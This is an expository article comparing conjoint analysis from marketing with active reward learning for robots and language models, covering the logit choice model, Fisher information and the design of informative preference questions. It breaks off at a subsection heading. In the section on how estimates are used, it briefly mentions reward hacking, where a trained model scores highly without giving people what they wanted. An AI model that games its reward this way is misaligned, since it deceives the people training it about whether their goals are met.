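# Conjoint analysis and active reward learning: shared results, missed lessons and separate literatures

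## What do conjoint analysis and active reward learning have in common?

Conjoint analysis is a survey method from market research. Researchers ask people to choose between, rate or rank whole products whose features have been deliberately varied, then use the answers to estimate how much people value each feature. Reward learning is a family of artificial intelligence methods for working out what a person wants a machine to do and expressing it as a reward function, a formula that scores every possible behaviour. In *active* reward learning, the machine also chooses the questions, aiming for those with the most informative answers.

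Marketing professors began publishing on conjoint analysis around 1970, while robots and language models that learn from human comparisons mostly date from the 2010s or later. In between, market researchers learned a good deal about which questions to ask, what mistakes people make in answering them and how to combine answers from many people. Much of this should carry over to AI because it depends only on the equation that links preferences to choices, which is the same in both fields. AI researchers used some of these findings, rediscovered others independently and missed the rest.

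### Two bags, two drives, two answers

Suppose a bag maker wants to know whether a phone pocket is worth adding to a laptop bag. A respondent sees two bags on a screen. Bag A costs $90 and has a padded sleeve and a phone pocket, and bag B costs $70 and has neither. The respondent picks one, then sees another pair with a different mix of features and prices, and so on for a dozen or more screens. The researcher can't isolate the pocket's effect from one answer, because the bags differ in several ways. Across all the screens, though, the pocket appears with and without the sleeve and at high and low prices, so the researcher can work out what it contributes by itself.

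Green, Krieger and Wind (2001), in *Thirty Years of Conjoint Analysis*, ranked conjoint analysis first among marketers' tools for studying how buyers make trade-offs. If the product is a bag, its price, sleeve and pocket are *attributes*, the values they can take are *levels*, and the utility that one level adds is its *part-worth*. Six attributes with four levels each make 4,096 possible bags, so researchers show people a small fraction, chosen so that the attributes vary independently of one another. In early studies, people rated whole products. Choosing between products has since become the standard form, according to Brauner (2026), in *From Prompts to Preferences*.

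The features and prices here are hypothetical, but *Fast Polyhedral Adaptive Conjoint Estimation* (Toubia, Simester and colleagues, 2003) tested its methods on real laptop bags, which were still prototypes. The bags went on sale partly because of the results, and sales of their features were consistent with the predictions.

In the experiments in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, a Stanford doctoral thesis (Bıyık, 2022), a robot takes the bag maker's place. It shows a person two trajectories, and the person picks one. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one attempt at a task, such as one drive down a simulated road. The car might go fast and pass close to another vehicle in one drive, and go slower and leave more room in the other. The software uses the answer to update its estimate of how this person weighs speed against clearance, then generates the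 next pair.

Both fields turned to comparisons because more direct methods work badly. *Preference Measurement*, a chapter of an online marketing textbook, explains that shoppers who rate attributes one at a time tend to call everything important, and that they understate what they would pay. In robotics, the more direct method was inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations of the task. But people find it hard to steer a robot arm with many joints, and even a competent demonstration can mislead about what they want. Bıyık cites work by Chandrayee Basu and colleagues suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves.

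For chatbots, the options are two answers to the same prompt, and a paid annotator or a user marks the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on a reward learned from such comparisons. It took hold in domains where the reward function was hard to write by hand, and early papers used the word "preferences" where later ones use "feedback", as Manning's *The Nature of Preferences* recounts. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a newer alternative, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Neither method requires selecting the comparisons strategically, but active versions add that step.

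All of these are *choice questions*, in which the person only picks an option. In a *metric question*, the person indicates how much they prefer one option to another. Both fields also use metric questions. Conjoint researchers used rating scales, and Bıyık gives users a slider bar between two trajectories.

### The logit choice model

We can describe each option by a list of numbers, called its features, such as the price, a 1 or 0 for the pocket, or the average speed. Utility is then a weighted sum of the features.

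u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

In conjoint analysis the weights are part-worths. In reward learning u is the reward, and the w's are *reward weights*. People do not always pick the option with the higher utility, since they misread, get tired or care about something missing from the feature list. The logit choice model allows for this by making the probability of a choice rise smoothly with the utility gap:

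P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[u(A) − u(B)]))

Suppose that for one respondent the padded sleeve adds 1.2 to a bag's utility, the phone pocket adds 0.6 and each extra dollar subtracts 0.04. Bag A gains 1.8 from its features and loses 0.8 from the extra $20, so its utility is higher by 1. The probability of choosing A is then 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. It would be 50% if the utilities were equal, 88% if A's were higher by 2 and 95% if A's were higher by 3.

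For the drives, suppose a person's reward weights are 0.25 per metre per second of speed and 0.5 per metre of clearance. A drive that is 4 metres per second slower than another but has 4 metres more clearance loses 1 unit of reward for speed and gains 2 for clearance. The gap is again 1, so the probability that the person prefers the slower drive is also 73%.

Anything the two options share cancels out in the subtraction, leaving only the *feature contrast*, which is the difference between their lists of features. For the bags, this is one sleeve, one pocket and twenty dollars. In both fields, designing a question means choosing a feature contrast.

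Each answer then serves as evidence. Suppose the person can be only one of two types, a cautious one who would choose the slower drive 73% of the time or a hurried one who would choose it 27% of the time, and the robot's software starts by giving each a probability of 50%. If the person picks the slower drive, the probability of "cautious" rises to 73%. A second identical answer raises it to 88%. Bıyık does this over a continuous range of weights, multiplying the current belief by the probability of each new answer. The robot learns nothing from a pair of drives if both types are equally likely to choose the same one, which is why queries are selected.

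The equation goes by several names. In statistics and in work on language models, it is usually called the Bradley–Terry model. Each item has a positive strength, and its probability of winning is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Strengths of 2.72 and 1 give 2.72/3.72, which is again 73%. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) defines utility as the logarithm of strength, which gives the formula above. Economists and marketers use the multinomial logit model, in which the probability of choosing an option is exp(u) for that option divided by the sum of exp(u) over all the options. With two options, dividing top and bottom by exp(u(A)) gives the same formula. Roboticists describe the human as "noisily optimal" or noisily rational and use the multinomial logit fraction with the reward multiplied by a constant, the *rationality coefficient*. Bıyık notes that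 this is the multinomial logit model, so all three models are the same for pairs.

The rationality coefficient in reward learning is the same quantity that conjoint researchers call scale. One way to derive the logit model is to assume that a person's momentary utility is the weighted sum plus random noise, which follows a slightly lopsided, bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. Researchers conventionally fix the variance of that noise at π²/6, which sets the unit of utility. *Preference Measurement* points out that a respondent whose part-worths are all twice as large is then indistinguishable from one with the same tastes who answers more consistently. Roboticists have the same problem, because doubling the rationality coefficient changes the predicted answers in the same way as doubling every reward weight.

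The methods differ in how they score items. The basic Bradley–Terry model fits a separate strength for each item, so it cannot score an item nobody has compared. Conjoint analysis and robot reward learning compute utility as a weighted sum of features, so a few weights can score products and robot trajectories that no one has seen. RLHF replaces the weighted sum with a neural network that scores answers. Engineers fit the network so that the logistic function of the difference between two answers' scores predicts the annotators' choices. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers. DPO computes the score from the language model itself, as a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the model in training and its probability under a fixed earlier copy. It uses these scores in the same logistic function.

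Conjoint analysis and active reward learning also share a weakness, because the equation makes fairly strong assumptions about how people choose. Odds must multiply along a chain, so if someone picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, they must pick A over C 88% of the time. The odds between two options also can't depend on what else is on offer, a property economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the standard counterexample, commuters are split evenly between cars and red buses. If the city paints half the buses blue, the model treats blue buses as a third option and predicts that the share of commuters who drive will fall from half to a third, though the paint gives no one a reason to stop driving.

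| Conjoint analysis | Active reward learning | Shared meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Part-worth | Reward weight | What a feature adds to utility |
| Product profile | Trajectory or chatbot answer | One option |
| Choice set | Query | The options on show in one question |
| Respondent | Annotator or user | The person who answers |
| Questionnaire design | Active query selection | Deciding what to ask |
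| Scale | Rationality coefficient | How closely choices follow utility |

Questionnaire design and active query selection are the loosest match in the table. Conjoint researchers often settle the whole questionnaire before the first respondent sees it, but some adapt it as they go. Sawtooth Software's Adaptive Conjoint Analysis (ACA), for example, chooses each question based on the respondent's earlier answers. In active reward learning, a robot normally chooses one query at a time, though Bıyık also develops methods that choose a batch of queries together to save computing time.

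### Common ancestry

The equation is older than both practices and was discovered more than once. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that the sensation a stimulus produces varies from one occasion to the next, and that a person comparing two stimuli reports whichever sensation is stronger at that moment. With normally distributed noise, this leads to the *probit* model, which is very similar to the logit. A year later the mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked out the logit version to rate chess players. Little then happened until 1952, when Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry found the model again without knowing of Zermelo's work. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) tells this history and adds that a 1988 paper derived the model from a maximum-entropy principle, apparently independently of a 1986 paper that had already done so.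 It also reports that logit and probit usually fit data almost equally well, so Bıyık's switch to probit for some reward models probably makes little difference.

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the model from the axiom that the relative chances of choosing two options do not depend on what else is available. If the axiom holds, the probability of choosing each option must be proportional to a fixed strength for that option. Two lines of work connect Luce's result to conjoint analysis and active reward learning.

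One goes straight into marketing. In 1964 Luce and John Tukey published a theory of "conjoint measurement", which describes when judgments of combinations can be used to build a separate scale for each part. Paul Green, a marketing professor, saw that it might explain how buyers make complicated purchases. *A short history of conjoint analysis*, in the trade magazine Quirk's, dates the method's arrival in marketing to an article that Green and Vithala Rao published in 1971. Luce and Tukey's theory did not include choice probabilities, which came through economics.

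In the mid-1960s, the economist Daniel McFadden began studying all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to travel by car or bus. Drawing on Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak, he made the multinomial logit model a practical tool. He then gave it a hard test by forecasting use of BART, San Francisco's new rail system, before it opened. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden's team surveyed individual travellers and predicted 6.3%, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. But McFadden wrote in Access Magazine that the team had overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep taking the bus, and was to some extent right for the wrong reasons. The forecast is therefore weaker support for the model than its accuracy suggests, though it was much closer than the official one. Marketing researchers also adopted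 the model. Peter Guadagni and John Little applied it to supermarket scanner data in 1983, and it now underlies choice-based conjoint.

AI researchers drew on the same earlier work. In the 2010s they developed RLHF and robots that learn a reward from comparisons, and DPO followed in 2023. A Stanford University textbook on machine learning from human preferences traces the field to Thurstone, Bradley and Terry, Luce and McFadden, although it attributes Zermelo's problem of ranking chess players to Bradley and Terry. Stanford's autumn 2026 course on the subject moves within a month from Bradley–Terry and random utility through Fisher information (a measure of how precisely the weights can be estimated from a set of questions) to RLHF and DPO. The textbook credits economics, psychology, statistics and computer science, but not marketing.

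### Where the two practices differ

In conjoint analysis, the researcher specifies the attributes before anyone answers, even if respondents never see them named. Brauner's survey platform, tested on 55 people's preferences about care robots, shows AI-generated pictures instead of tables, but every picture comes from a list of levels the researcher set. Much of robot reward learning similarly uses known features and a linear reward. A neural network trained for RLHF forms its own internal features from raw text, so nobody can read part-worths off it. Its uncertainty is also harder to measure, which makes it harder to pick informative questions. Bıyık points out that keeping a full probability distribution over the weights becomes infeasible as their number grows, while the usual way of training a large network yields a single best estimate.

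A linear reward can fail even on a small problem. Bıyık had users teach a robot a version of mini-golf with eight targets, each worth a different score to the user. A reward that is linear in the features of the shot is always highest near the corners of the area the robot can reach, so the linear learner's queries kept returning to shots at the edge. After 15 queries, a more flexible model predicted users' choices significantly better. A conjoint researcher would probably have treated the target as one attribute with eight levels and estimated a part-worth for each, which can fit any pattern of scores. A linear model is therefore less restrictive in marketing than it sounds, provided that someone can list the levels in advance. Interactions are a problem in both fields. For example, a plain sum of part-worths can't represent a buyer who values a fast processor more in a laptop with a good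 screen.

The data also differ in how many people take part and how many answers each person gives. In *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, Toubia, Hauser and Simester describe a study for the design of executive education programmes in which 354 people answered questions with four options each. This is the typical form of a conjoint study, with many respondents, anywhere from a handful to a few dozen answers from each, and a client who wants to know how tastes vary among them. Robot experiments are smaller. Bıyık, for example, tested slider questions on groups of 18 and 14 people. RLHF uses very large datasets that mix the answers of many annotators, and usually fits one reward model for everybody. Conjoint analysts routinely consider how much one person's estimate should borrow from other people's answers, but fitting a single pooled reward model skips that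 question.

The two fields also use their estimates differently. A firm puts part-worths into a forecast of demand, compares a few products it could make, and later sees the sales. *Preference Measurement* advises keeping levels within a feasible range, because no data support part-worths outside the range that respondents saw. Reward learning ends in a policy, the rule by which a machine selects its actions, and training pushes the policy toward whatever scores highest, including behaviour unlike anything the annotators compared. The Stanford University textbook lists the result among the open problems of RLHF as reward hacking, in which the model earns a high reward without giving people what they wanted. A bag maker that somewhat overrates the phone pocket loses some sales, whereas training can end up optimizing for an equally large error in a reward weight. Reward learning can therefore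 adopt conjoint findings about how to estimate weights more safely than conjoint habits about how much error to accept.

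## Why does the most informative question depend on the unknown preferences?

A researcher learns little from a question that everyone would answer the same way. Suppose two laptop bags cost the same and only one has a padded sleeve. Nearly all respondents will take the sleeve, whether it is worth $10 to them or $40. If the bag with the sleeve cost $25 more, the answers would separate the respondents who value it at $40 from those who value it at $10. But to choose that price, the researcher already needs some idea of what the sleeve is worth to respondents, which is what the survey is meant to find out.

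The most informative question depends on the preferences it is meant to measure, and the logit choice model expresses this dependence as a formula. Conjoint researchers had several ways of handling the problem by 2001, and researchers working on RLHF and DPO encountered the same formula two decades later.

### How much one answer reveals

Let x be the feature contrast, w the unknown weights and p the probability that the person picks the first option. Under the logit model p = 1/(1 + exp(−w·x)), where w·x is the utility gap. Record the answer as y = 1 if the person picks the first option and y = 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood, which scores how well a set of weights accounts for the answer, is then

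y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)

As the utility gap grows, p rises at the rate p(1 − p). Differentiating the log-likelihood with respect to w therefore gives (y − p)x, so a surprising answer pulls the estimate further than an expected one. Differentiating again gives −p(1 − p)xxᵀ. Here xxᵀ is the outer product of the contrast with itself, a square table holding the product of every pair of its entries. The Fisher information is the expected value of this second derivative with the sign reversed:

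I(w) = p(1 − p) xxᵀ

The information from separate answers adds up. With many answers, the inverse of the total information approximates the variance of the estimated weights, and no unbiased estimator can have a smaller variance than this inverse.

The outer product determines which combination of weights a question measures, and p(1 − p) determines how well. The second factor is the variance of a coin toss that comes up heads with probability p, so it peaks at 50% and shrinks towards zero as the choice becomes certain. For a given contrast, it falls off like this:

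| Utility gap | Chance of picking the better option | p(1 − p) | Answers needed to match one toss-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 14 |

The slides for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* introduce the factor through school tests, where it has the same form. An exam question is most informative about a pupil who has an even chance of getting it right, so an examiner who wants to measure ability precisely should match the questions' difficulty to the pupil's ability. But the examiner does not know that ability beforehand.

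This dependence does not arise in linear regression. Suppose a person answers a rating question with a number equal to the utility gap plus noise, and the noise has the same variance s² for every question. The information in the answer is then xxᵀ/s², which does not depend on w. A researcher can therefore choose the best set of rating questions before anyone answers, and that set is best for every respondent. With choice questions, the information depends on w through p.

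The most informative question still depends on the unknown preferences when each question offers more options. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues, 2026) derives the information in a choice among several options as the covariance matrix of the options' features, with each option counted in proportion to its probability of being chosen. Those probabilities depend on the unknown preference weights.

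### An example in which the better design changes

Comparing sets of questions requires reducing each information matrix to one number, usually its determinant, which is the basis of D-efficiency. A larger determinant means a smaller region of plausible weights. With two weights, the region is an ellipse whose area is proportional to one over the square root of the determinant. With K weights, conjoint researchers usually take the Kth root of the determinant, so that doubling the number of respondents doubles the score.

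Suppose there are two attributes, and the options in each question differ by at most one unit on each. In a question with contrast (1, 1), the first option has one more unit of each attribute. In (1, −1), the person has to trade one attribute against the other, and in (1, 0), only the first attribute differs. Design A consists of (1, 1) and (1, −1), and Design C consists of (1, −1) and (1, 0). Two answers can't determine two weights, so suppose a researcher puts each question to many people with the same tastes.

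With two questions and two weights, the determinant is the product of the two p(1 − p) factors and the squared area of the parallelogram that the two contrasts span. The squared area is 4 for design A, whose contrasts are at right angles, and 1 for design C.

If both weights are zero, respondents are equally likely to choose either option, so every factor is 0.25. Design A's determinant is 0.25 × 0.25 × 4 = 0.25, and design C's is 0.25 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.0625. The square root of their ratio is 2, so C would need twice as many respondents to do as well as A. No other pair of questions of this kind does better than A.

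If both weights are 2, the trade-off question (1, −1) still splits people evenly, so its factor stays at 0.25. But the utility gap in (1, 1) is now 4, so 98% of people give the same answer and the factor drops to about 0.018. The gap in (1, 0) is only 2, for a factor of 0.105. Design A's determinant is 0.25 × 0.018 × 4, or about 0.018, while design C's is 0.25 × 0.105 × 1, or about 0.026. C is now better, and A would need about 22% more respondents to match it. C is also better on the other two criteria in the Stanford slides, which are the average variance of the weights (A-optimality) and the precision of the worst-measured combination of weights (E-optimality).

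When the two weights are equal, design A is best below about 1.66 and design C is best above it. Someone with weights of (1, 1) should get design A. Someone with the same relative tastes who answers twice as consistently should get design C, because the weights reflect both consistency and strength of preference, so theirs are (2, 2). The best questions therefore depend on how reliably people answer as well as on what they like.

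Maximising the p(1 − p) factor alone means pairing options of nearly equal utility, a practice called utility balance. But the information from a question also depends on the contrast between the options. Two identical options have equal utility, but the contrast between them is zero, so the answer reveals nothing.

### Marketing's ways around the problem

The oldest solution was to design the questionnaire as if every part-worth were zero, meaning that respondents had no preferences. Every choice is then a toss-up, so the factor is 0.25 for every pair and no longer affects the comparison between designs. This makes the problem the same as in linear regression, for which statisticians had already catalogued good designs. The zero-weight design is reasonable if the real part-worths are small. In the example above, the zero-weight design is A, which needs 22% more respondents than C if both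 weights are 2 and more than twice as many if both are 3.

In 1996 the marketing researchers Joel Huber and Klaus Zwerina argued that researchers usually know enough to improve on a standard design. In *The Importance of Utility Balance in Efficient Choice Designs*, they started from a standard design and a rough guess at the part-worths. They swapped attribute levels between the options in a question, or relabelled the levels throughout the design, and kept the changes that raised the D-efficiency calculated as if the guess were correct. They reported that this cut the number of respondents needed for a given precision by 10% to 50%. Statisticians call such a design *locally optimal*, because it is best only when the true part-worths are close to the guess.

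The guess can come from a pretest on a small sample. In 2001, Neeraj Arora and Huber used estimates of the population's average part-worths to build one questionnaire for everybody, a method they called aggregate customization. In simulations and a field study, it gave better estimates of individuals' part-worths and better predictions of their choices. But it relies on the average describing most people fairly well. If half of the respondents want a feature and half want to avoid it, the average part-worth is near zero, and a design built around it suits neither half.

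A wrong guess can also be worse than no guess. Suppose a researcher expects weights of (2, 2) and uses design C, but the true weights are (2, −2). Almost all respondents would then answer the trade-off question the same way. C's determinant falls to about 0.0019, while A's is still 0.018, so C would need about three times as many respondents as A. If the guess had been right, C would have needed about 18% fewer.

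In *D-efficient or Deficient?* (2018), Joan Walker and colleagues measured this risk for surveys that ask travellers to trade time against money. They built one design around a guess that an hour of travel time was worth $20. Of the designs they compared, this one was the most efficient when the true value was between $10 and $30, but the least efficient when it was below $5 or above $40. Random and orthogonal designs were robust over a much wider range of values. Designs that took their guess from a small first survey were also less robust than designs that used no guess.

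Averaging over a range of guesses is safer than relying on one. In 2001 Zsolt Sándor and Michel Wedel asked managers what they expected the part-worths to be and how sure they were, turned the replies into a probability distribution, and looked for the design that did best on average over it. This is called a *Bayesian* design. Suppose a manager is certain the first weight is 2 but can't say whether the second is 2 or −2. A common Bayesian criterion averages the logarithm of the determinant over the two possibilities. By that criterion, design C is better than design A only if the manager is more than 85% sure that the second weight is positive. If the manager is 70% sure, the researcher should still use A, even though C is better in the likelier case. Managers who are confident but wrong will still produce a bad design.

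The researcher can also update the guess during the interview and choose each question after seeing the previous answers. Stanford's slides give a simple rule for such a *sequential* design. If Σ is the covariance matrix that describes the current uncertainty about the weights, a question with contrast x raises the logarithm of the determinant by

log(1 + p(1 − p) xᵀΣx)

The term xᵀΣx is the current uncertainty about the utility gap. A good next question therefore has an uncertain utility gap and an answer that is hard to predict from the current estimate. Suppose each weight started with a variance of 100 and the researcher has asked (1, −1) once. If the current estimates are (0, 0), the product p(1 − p)xᵀΣx is 50 for (1, 1) and about 13 for (1, 0), so the rule picks (1, 1) and completes design A. If the estimates are (2, 2), the product is 3.5 for (1, 1) and 5.4 for (1, 0), so the rule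 picks (1, 0) and completes design C.

The polyhedral method of Toubia and colleagues also picks each question from the respondent's earlier answers, but it tracks which part-worths are still possible instead of calculating Fisher information. Sequential designs can give each person different questions, which a pretest can't. But early estimates are based on a few noisy answers, so the first few redesigned questions may be poorly suited to the respondent's actual preferences.

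### Reward learning and the zero-weight design

Most of the researchers who brought optimal design to RLHF removed the unknown weights from the design problem instead of guessing them. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) starts with a set of questions, each with two or more candidate answers, and calculates how often to ask each one. If people rate every answer with a number, the problem is linear regression, and the information doesn't depend on the weights. If people rank the answers, the information does depend on the weights, through factors that vary with the choice probabilities. The paper assumes that the vector of reward weights and every answer's feature vector have length at most 1. This keeps the choice probabilities away from 0 and 1, so the factors can't fall below some positive lower bound. The method replaces the factors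 with this worst-case value and maximizes the determinant of the resulting matrix.

Replacing every factor with the same number is equivalent to marketing's zero-weight design. It changes the determinants of all designs in the same proportion, so the number doesn't affect which design wins. For pairs, the floor that Mukherjee and colleagues derive is about 0.005, and the value when both answers are equally likely is 0.25, but both lead to the same questions. The equivalence also holds for rankings of longer lists, because at zero weights all orders are equally likely and every pair of answers in a list counts equally.

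Mukherjee and colleagues cite the statistical literature on optimal design but no conjoint studies. They build on a 1960 theorem by Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz, who proved that for linear regression, the design with the largest determinant also minimizes the largest prediction variance over all the questions in the stock. Mukherjee and colleagues extend the theorem to lists of answers, which lets them guarantee that the errors in their reward estimates shrink at a known rate. The worst-case floor appears in the guarantee as a constant.

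Their designs did well in simulations. On questions from Nectar, a public collection of chatbot answers, the best rival method needed 500 rankings to reach its lowest error, and their designs reached that error with 150. On a dataset from Anthropic, the figures were 1,000 and 300. The features and questions were real, but a model fitted to each dataset generated the feedback, so the simulated people followed the assumed choice model perfectly.

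The same paper also tests whether a pilot would have been better. It simulates 500 choices between pairs, with 36 reward weights to estimate. The pilot versions use the zero-weight design for the first 100 to 400 choices, estimate the weights from them, and use a locally optimal design based on that estimate for the rest. For comparison, the paper also tests a design based on the true weights, which nobody would know in practice.

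| Design | Largest prediction error | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-weight (worst case) | 15.8 | 10.7% |
| Pilot of 100 choices | 100.4 | 14.2% |
| Pilot of 200 choices | 65.8 | 11.4% |
| Pilot of 300 choices | 30.5 | 10.3% |
| Pilot of 400 choices | 19.8 | 10.4% |
| True weights | 9.2 | 9.2% |

Designing the questions with the true weights would have cut the largest error by about 40%, so the p(1 − p) factor matters. But using an estimate from 100 choices, fewer than three per weight, made the largest error six times as high as it was with the zero-weight design, which ignores the factor. Walker and colleagues found much the same with small first surveys. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that there is no strong case for designs based on an estimate, which seems too broad, because they tested only the most fragile kind, which treats one early estimate as the truth and never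 revises it. They did not try averaging over the uncertainty, as Sándor and Wedel did, or updating the estimate as answers came in. Also, designs based on pilots of 300 and 400 choices did about as well as the zero-weight design at ranking answers correctly.

Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, drop the factor from the design. They want to choose all the pairs before labelling begins, since companies usually send annotators large batches and can't wait for each answer before choosing the next pair. Their information matrix is an unweighted sum of the outer products of the feature contrasts, which again gives the zero-weight design.

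The possible loss from ignoring the factor depends on an assumption they share with Mukherjee and colleagues, that the reward weights and the features both have length at most 1. The utility gap between two answers then can't exceed 2, so annotators never agree on a pair more than 88% of the time, and the factor always lies between 0.105 and 0.25. Ignoring it could at worst mean collecting about 2.4 times as many answers as the ideal design needs. If annotators agree on some pairs more than 88% of the time, the assumption fails and the loss can be larger.

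Scheid and colleagues prove that their method is optimal in the worst case, up to constants and logarithmic terms. They measure *simple regret*, the most reward that could be lost on a single prompt by using the estimated weights to pick the best answer. Their upper bound and the lower bound for any possible method are both proportional to the number of weights divided by the square root of the number of labels. But the constants in the two bounds differ by a factor of more than 10,000, which is far too wide a gap to show whether a design that used p(1 − p) would be better. The paper has no experiments that could settle this.

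The third method is for agents that must act to produce something to compare. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) has a learning agent collect a batch of trajectory pairs, then selects the ones worth showing to a person. The method adds pairs one at a time, always taking the one that increases the determinant most, and stops early if the selected pairs already contain as much information as asking about the whole batch once. It also calculates the information without p(1 − p), so it uses a zero-weight design within each batch.

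The factor p(1 − p) reappears in Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' guarantees as a constant κ, which is one divided by the smallest value the factor could take. κ is 4 if every choice is a toss-up and about 57 if utility gaps can reach 4. The bound on the agent's *regret*, the total reward it loses while learning, grows with the square root of κ. They explain that keeping the factor would remove κ from one step of the proof, but that in earlier work κ returned in the final bound. Updating the matrix also takes much less computation without the factor. In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, their method needed far fewer comparisons than asking about every pair and performed slightly better. A formula supplied the preferences in this experiment, and they did not compare their design with one that kept the factor.

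Schacht and colleagues reach the zero-weight design by a different argument. Their system learns a user's taste in pictures by showing four AI-generated images at a time and asking for the best. They reject the worst-case approach and replace each choice probability with its average over all the preferences a user might have. If tastes in opposite directions are equally likely, the average probability of choosing either image in a pair is exactly one half. For four images they use a quarter for each, which they describe as a reasonable approximation when the images are diverse.

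Unlike Sándor and Wedel's method, this one averages the choice probabilities before computing the information, which makes lopsided questions look much more informative than they are. Suppose a user is equally likely to have weights of (2, 2) or (−2, −2). The probability of picking the first option in question (1, 1) is then either 98% or 2%, which averages to 50%. A probability of 50% gives a factor of 0.25, but the factor is 0.018 for either set of weights, so the average information is also 0.018. A full Bayesian design would avoid this mistake, but the authors think it would take too much computation, since it would involve averaging over preferences for every possible set of images.

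The system still did better than asking random questions. In one test, GPT-4.1-mini stood in for users with ten different tastes, such as "noir" or "watercolor". The learned weights predicted about 60% of its later choices among four images, where guessing would get 25%. They stayed accurate with few training questions, while weights learned from random questions got worse. The paper also describes an adaptive version, which uses the toss-up assumption for the first batch and estimated probabilities after that. This sequential design would bring the factor back.

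### Keeping the factor in DPO

Of the five methods, only the one in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Kveton, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps p(1 − p) from the start. Branislav Kveton had also worked on the worst-case designs of Mukherjee and colleagues.

 

The paper treats the language model's last layer as a list of features and assumes that the logarithm of an answer's probability is linear in them, up to a normalizing constant. Differentiating twice, as at the start of this section, then gives p(1 − p) times the outer product of the feature contrast with itself, multiplied by the square of DPO's scaling constant. While the model is still identical to its fixed earlier copy, every answer has the same score, so p is 1/2 for every pair. DPO therefore begins at the zero-weight design, and the factor p(1 − p) starts to matter as training moves the model away from the copy.

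Kveton and colleagues describe two algorithms. ADPO is a sequential design that estimates the model's parameters from the answers so far, computes p(1 − p) for the candidate pairs, and asks about the pair that raises the determinant most. To save computation, it re-estimates only in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. ADPO+ is for cases where people have already labelled every pair and the aim is to train on fewer of them. It estimates p(1 − p) from all the labels before choosing any pairs, which a researcher who still has to collect labels can't do.

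To guard against poor early estimates, ADPO also shrinks each estimated utility gap towards zero by three standard errors before computing the factor. The standard errors are large early on, so the algorithm treats the options in nearly every pair as equally likely to be chosen and behaves much like a zero-weight design. It relies on the estimates more as they become precise. Removing this shrinkage made no major difference to the trends at larger sample sizes.

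Kveton and colleagues tested the algorithms on simulated preferences built from image datasets, with 384 features and about 65,000 candidate pairs. One rival method was APO, by Nirjhar Das and colleagues, who proved their results for a form that keeps the factor p(1 − p) but ran their experiments with a simpler form that drops it. Kveton and colleagues also used the simpler form. On the first dataset, ADPO+ needed fewer than 16,384 labels to match the lowest maximum error that APO reached with 32,768, and fewer than 8,192 to match random selection's lowest error. Good estimates of p(1 − p) can therefore halve the data that a zero-weight design needs. ADPO, which had to learn the factor as it went, came second on maximum error and beat all the rival methods on every measure at larger sample sizes.

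This seems to contradict the pilot experiment of Mukherjee and colleagues, but the amounts of data were very different. Their pilots had between 3 and 11 choices per weight, and they never updated the estimate. The image experiments ranged from about 5 to 85 labels per weight, with repeated updates. Most likely, estimating the factor helps once there are a few dozen answers per weight, and a zero-weight design is safer before then. No experiment in either paper varies the amount of data and the updating separately, so the updating may explain some of the improvement.

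The advantage was less clear on real language models. Kveton and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2 and Phi-3 on subsets of 5,000 Nectar prompts, using 4,096 features. ADPO+ clearly produced the widest margin between good and bad answers, but ADPO was only among the best three of the five methods at larger sample sizes. No method stood out in how often the model preferred the right answer. Kveton and colleagues suspect that many of the paired answers were about equally good, so small changes in the model could flip their order. Even with all 5,000 prompts, there was also barely one label per feature weight, well short of what the simulations suggest ADPO needs.

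## How close in appeal should the two options be?

Sawtooth Software designed ACA to ask about pairs of products that are as close as possible in estimated utility. Conjoint researchers widely believed that such hard choices were the informative ones. Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, trace this method of selecting questions to the late 1970s.

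Fisher information supports this belief only in part. Bringing the options closer in utility raises the factor p(1 − p), but the easiest way to do that is to make the products alike, which shrinks the feature contrast.

### Options that differ in one attribute

Suppose the options differ in a single attribute with a weight of 1. The utility gap then equals the contrast x, and the information in one answer is x²p(1 − p).

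| Contrast | Expected split | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50:50 | 0 |
| 1 | 73:27 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 88:12 | 0.42 |
| 2.4 | 92:8 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 95:5 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 98:2 | 0.28 |

In the best question, one option is much more likely to be chosen than the other. Making the contrast somewhat too large is also safer than making it too small, since a contrast of 4 still yields more information than a contrast of 1.

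The best contrast depends on the weight, but the best utility gap is always 2.4, which splits respondents 92:8. If each extra dollar lowers a laptop bag's utility by 0.04, the most informative price difference between two otherwise identical bags is $60. A difference of $20 would split respondents more evenly, 69:31, but each answer would provide less than a third as much information. At $60, nearly everyone takes the cheaper bag, and the researcher estimates the weight on price from the small share who don't.

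### Options that differ in several attributes

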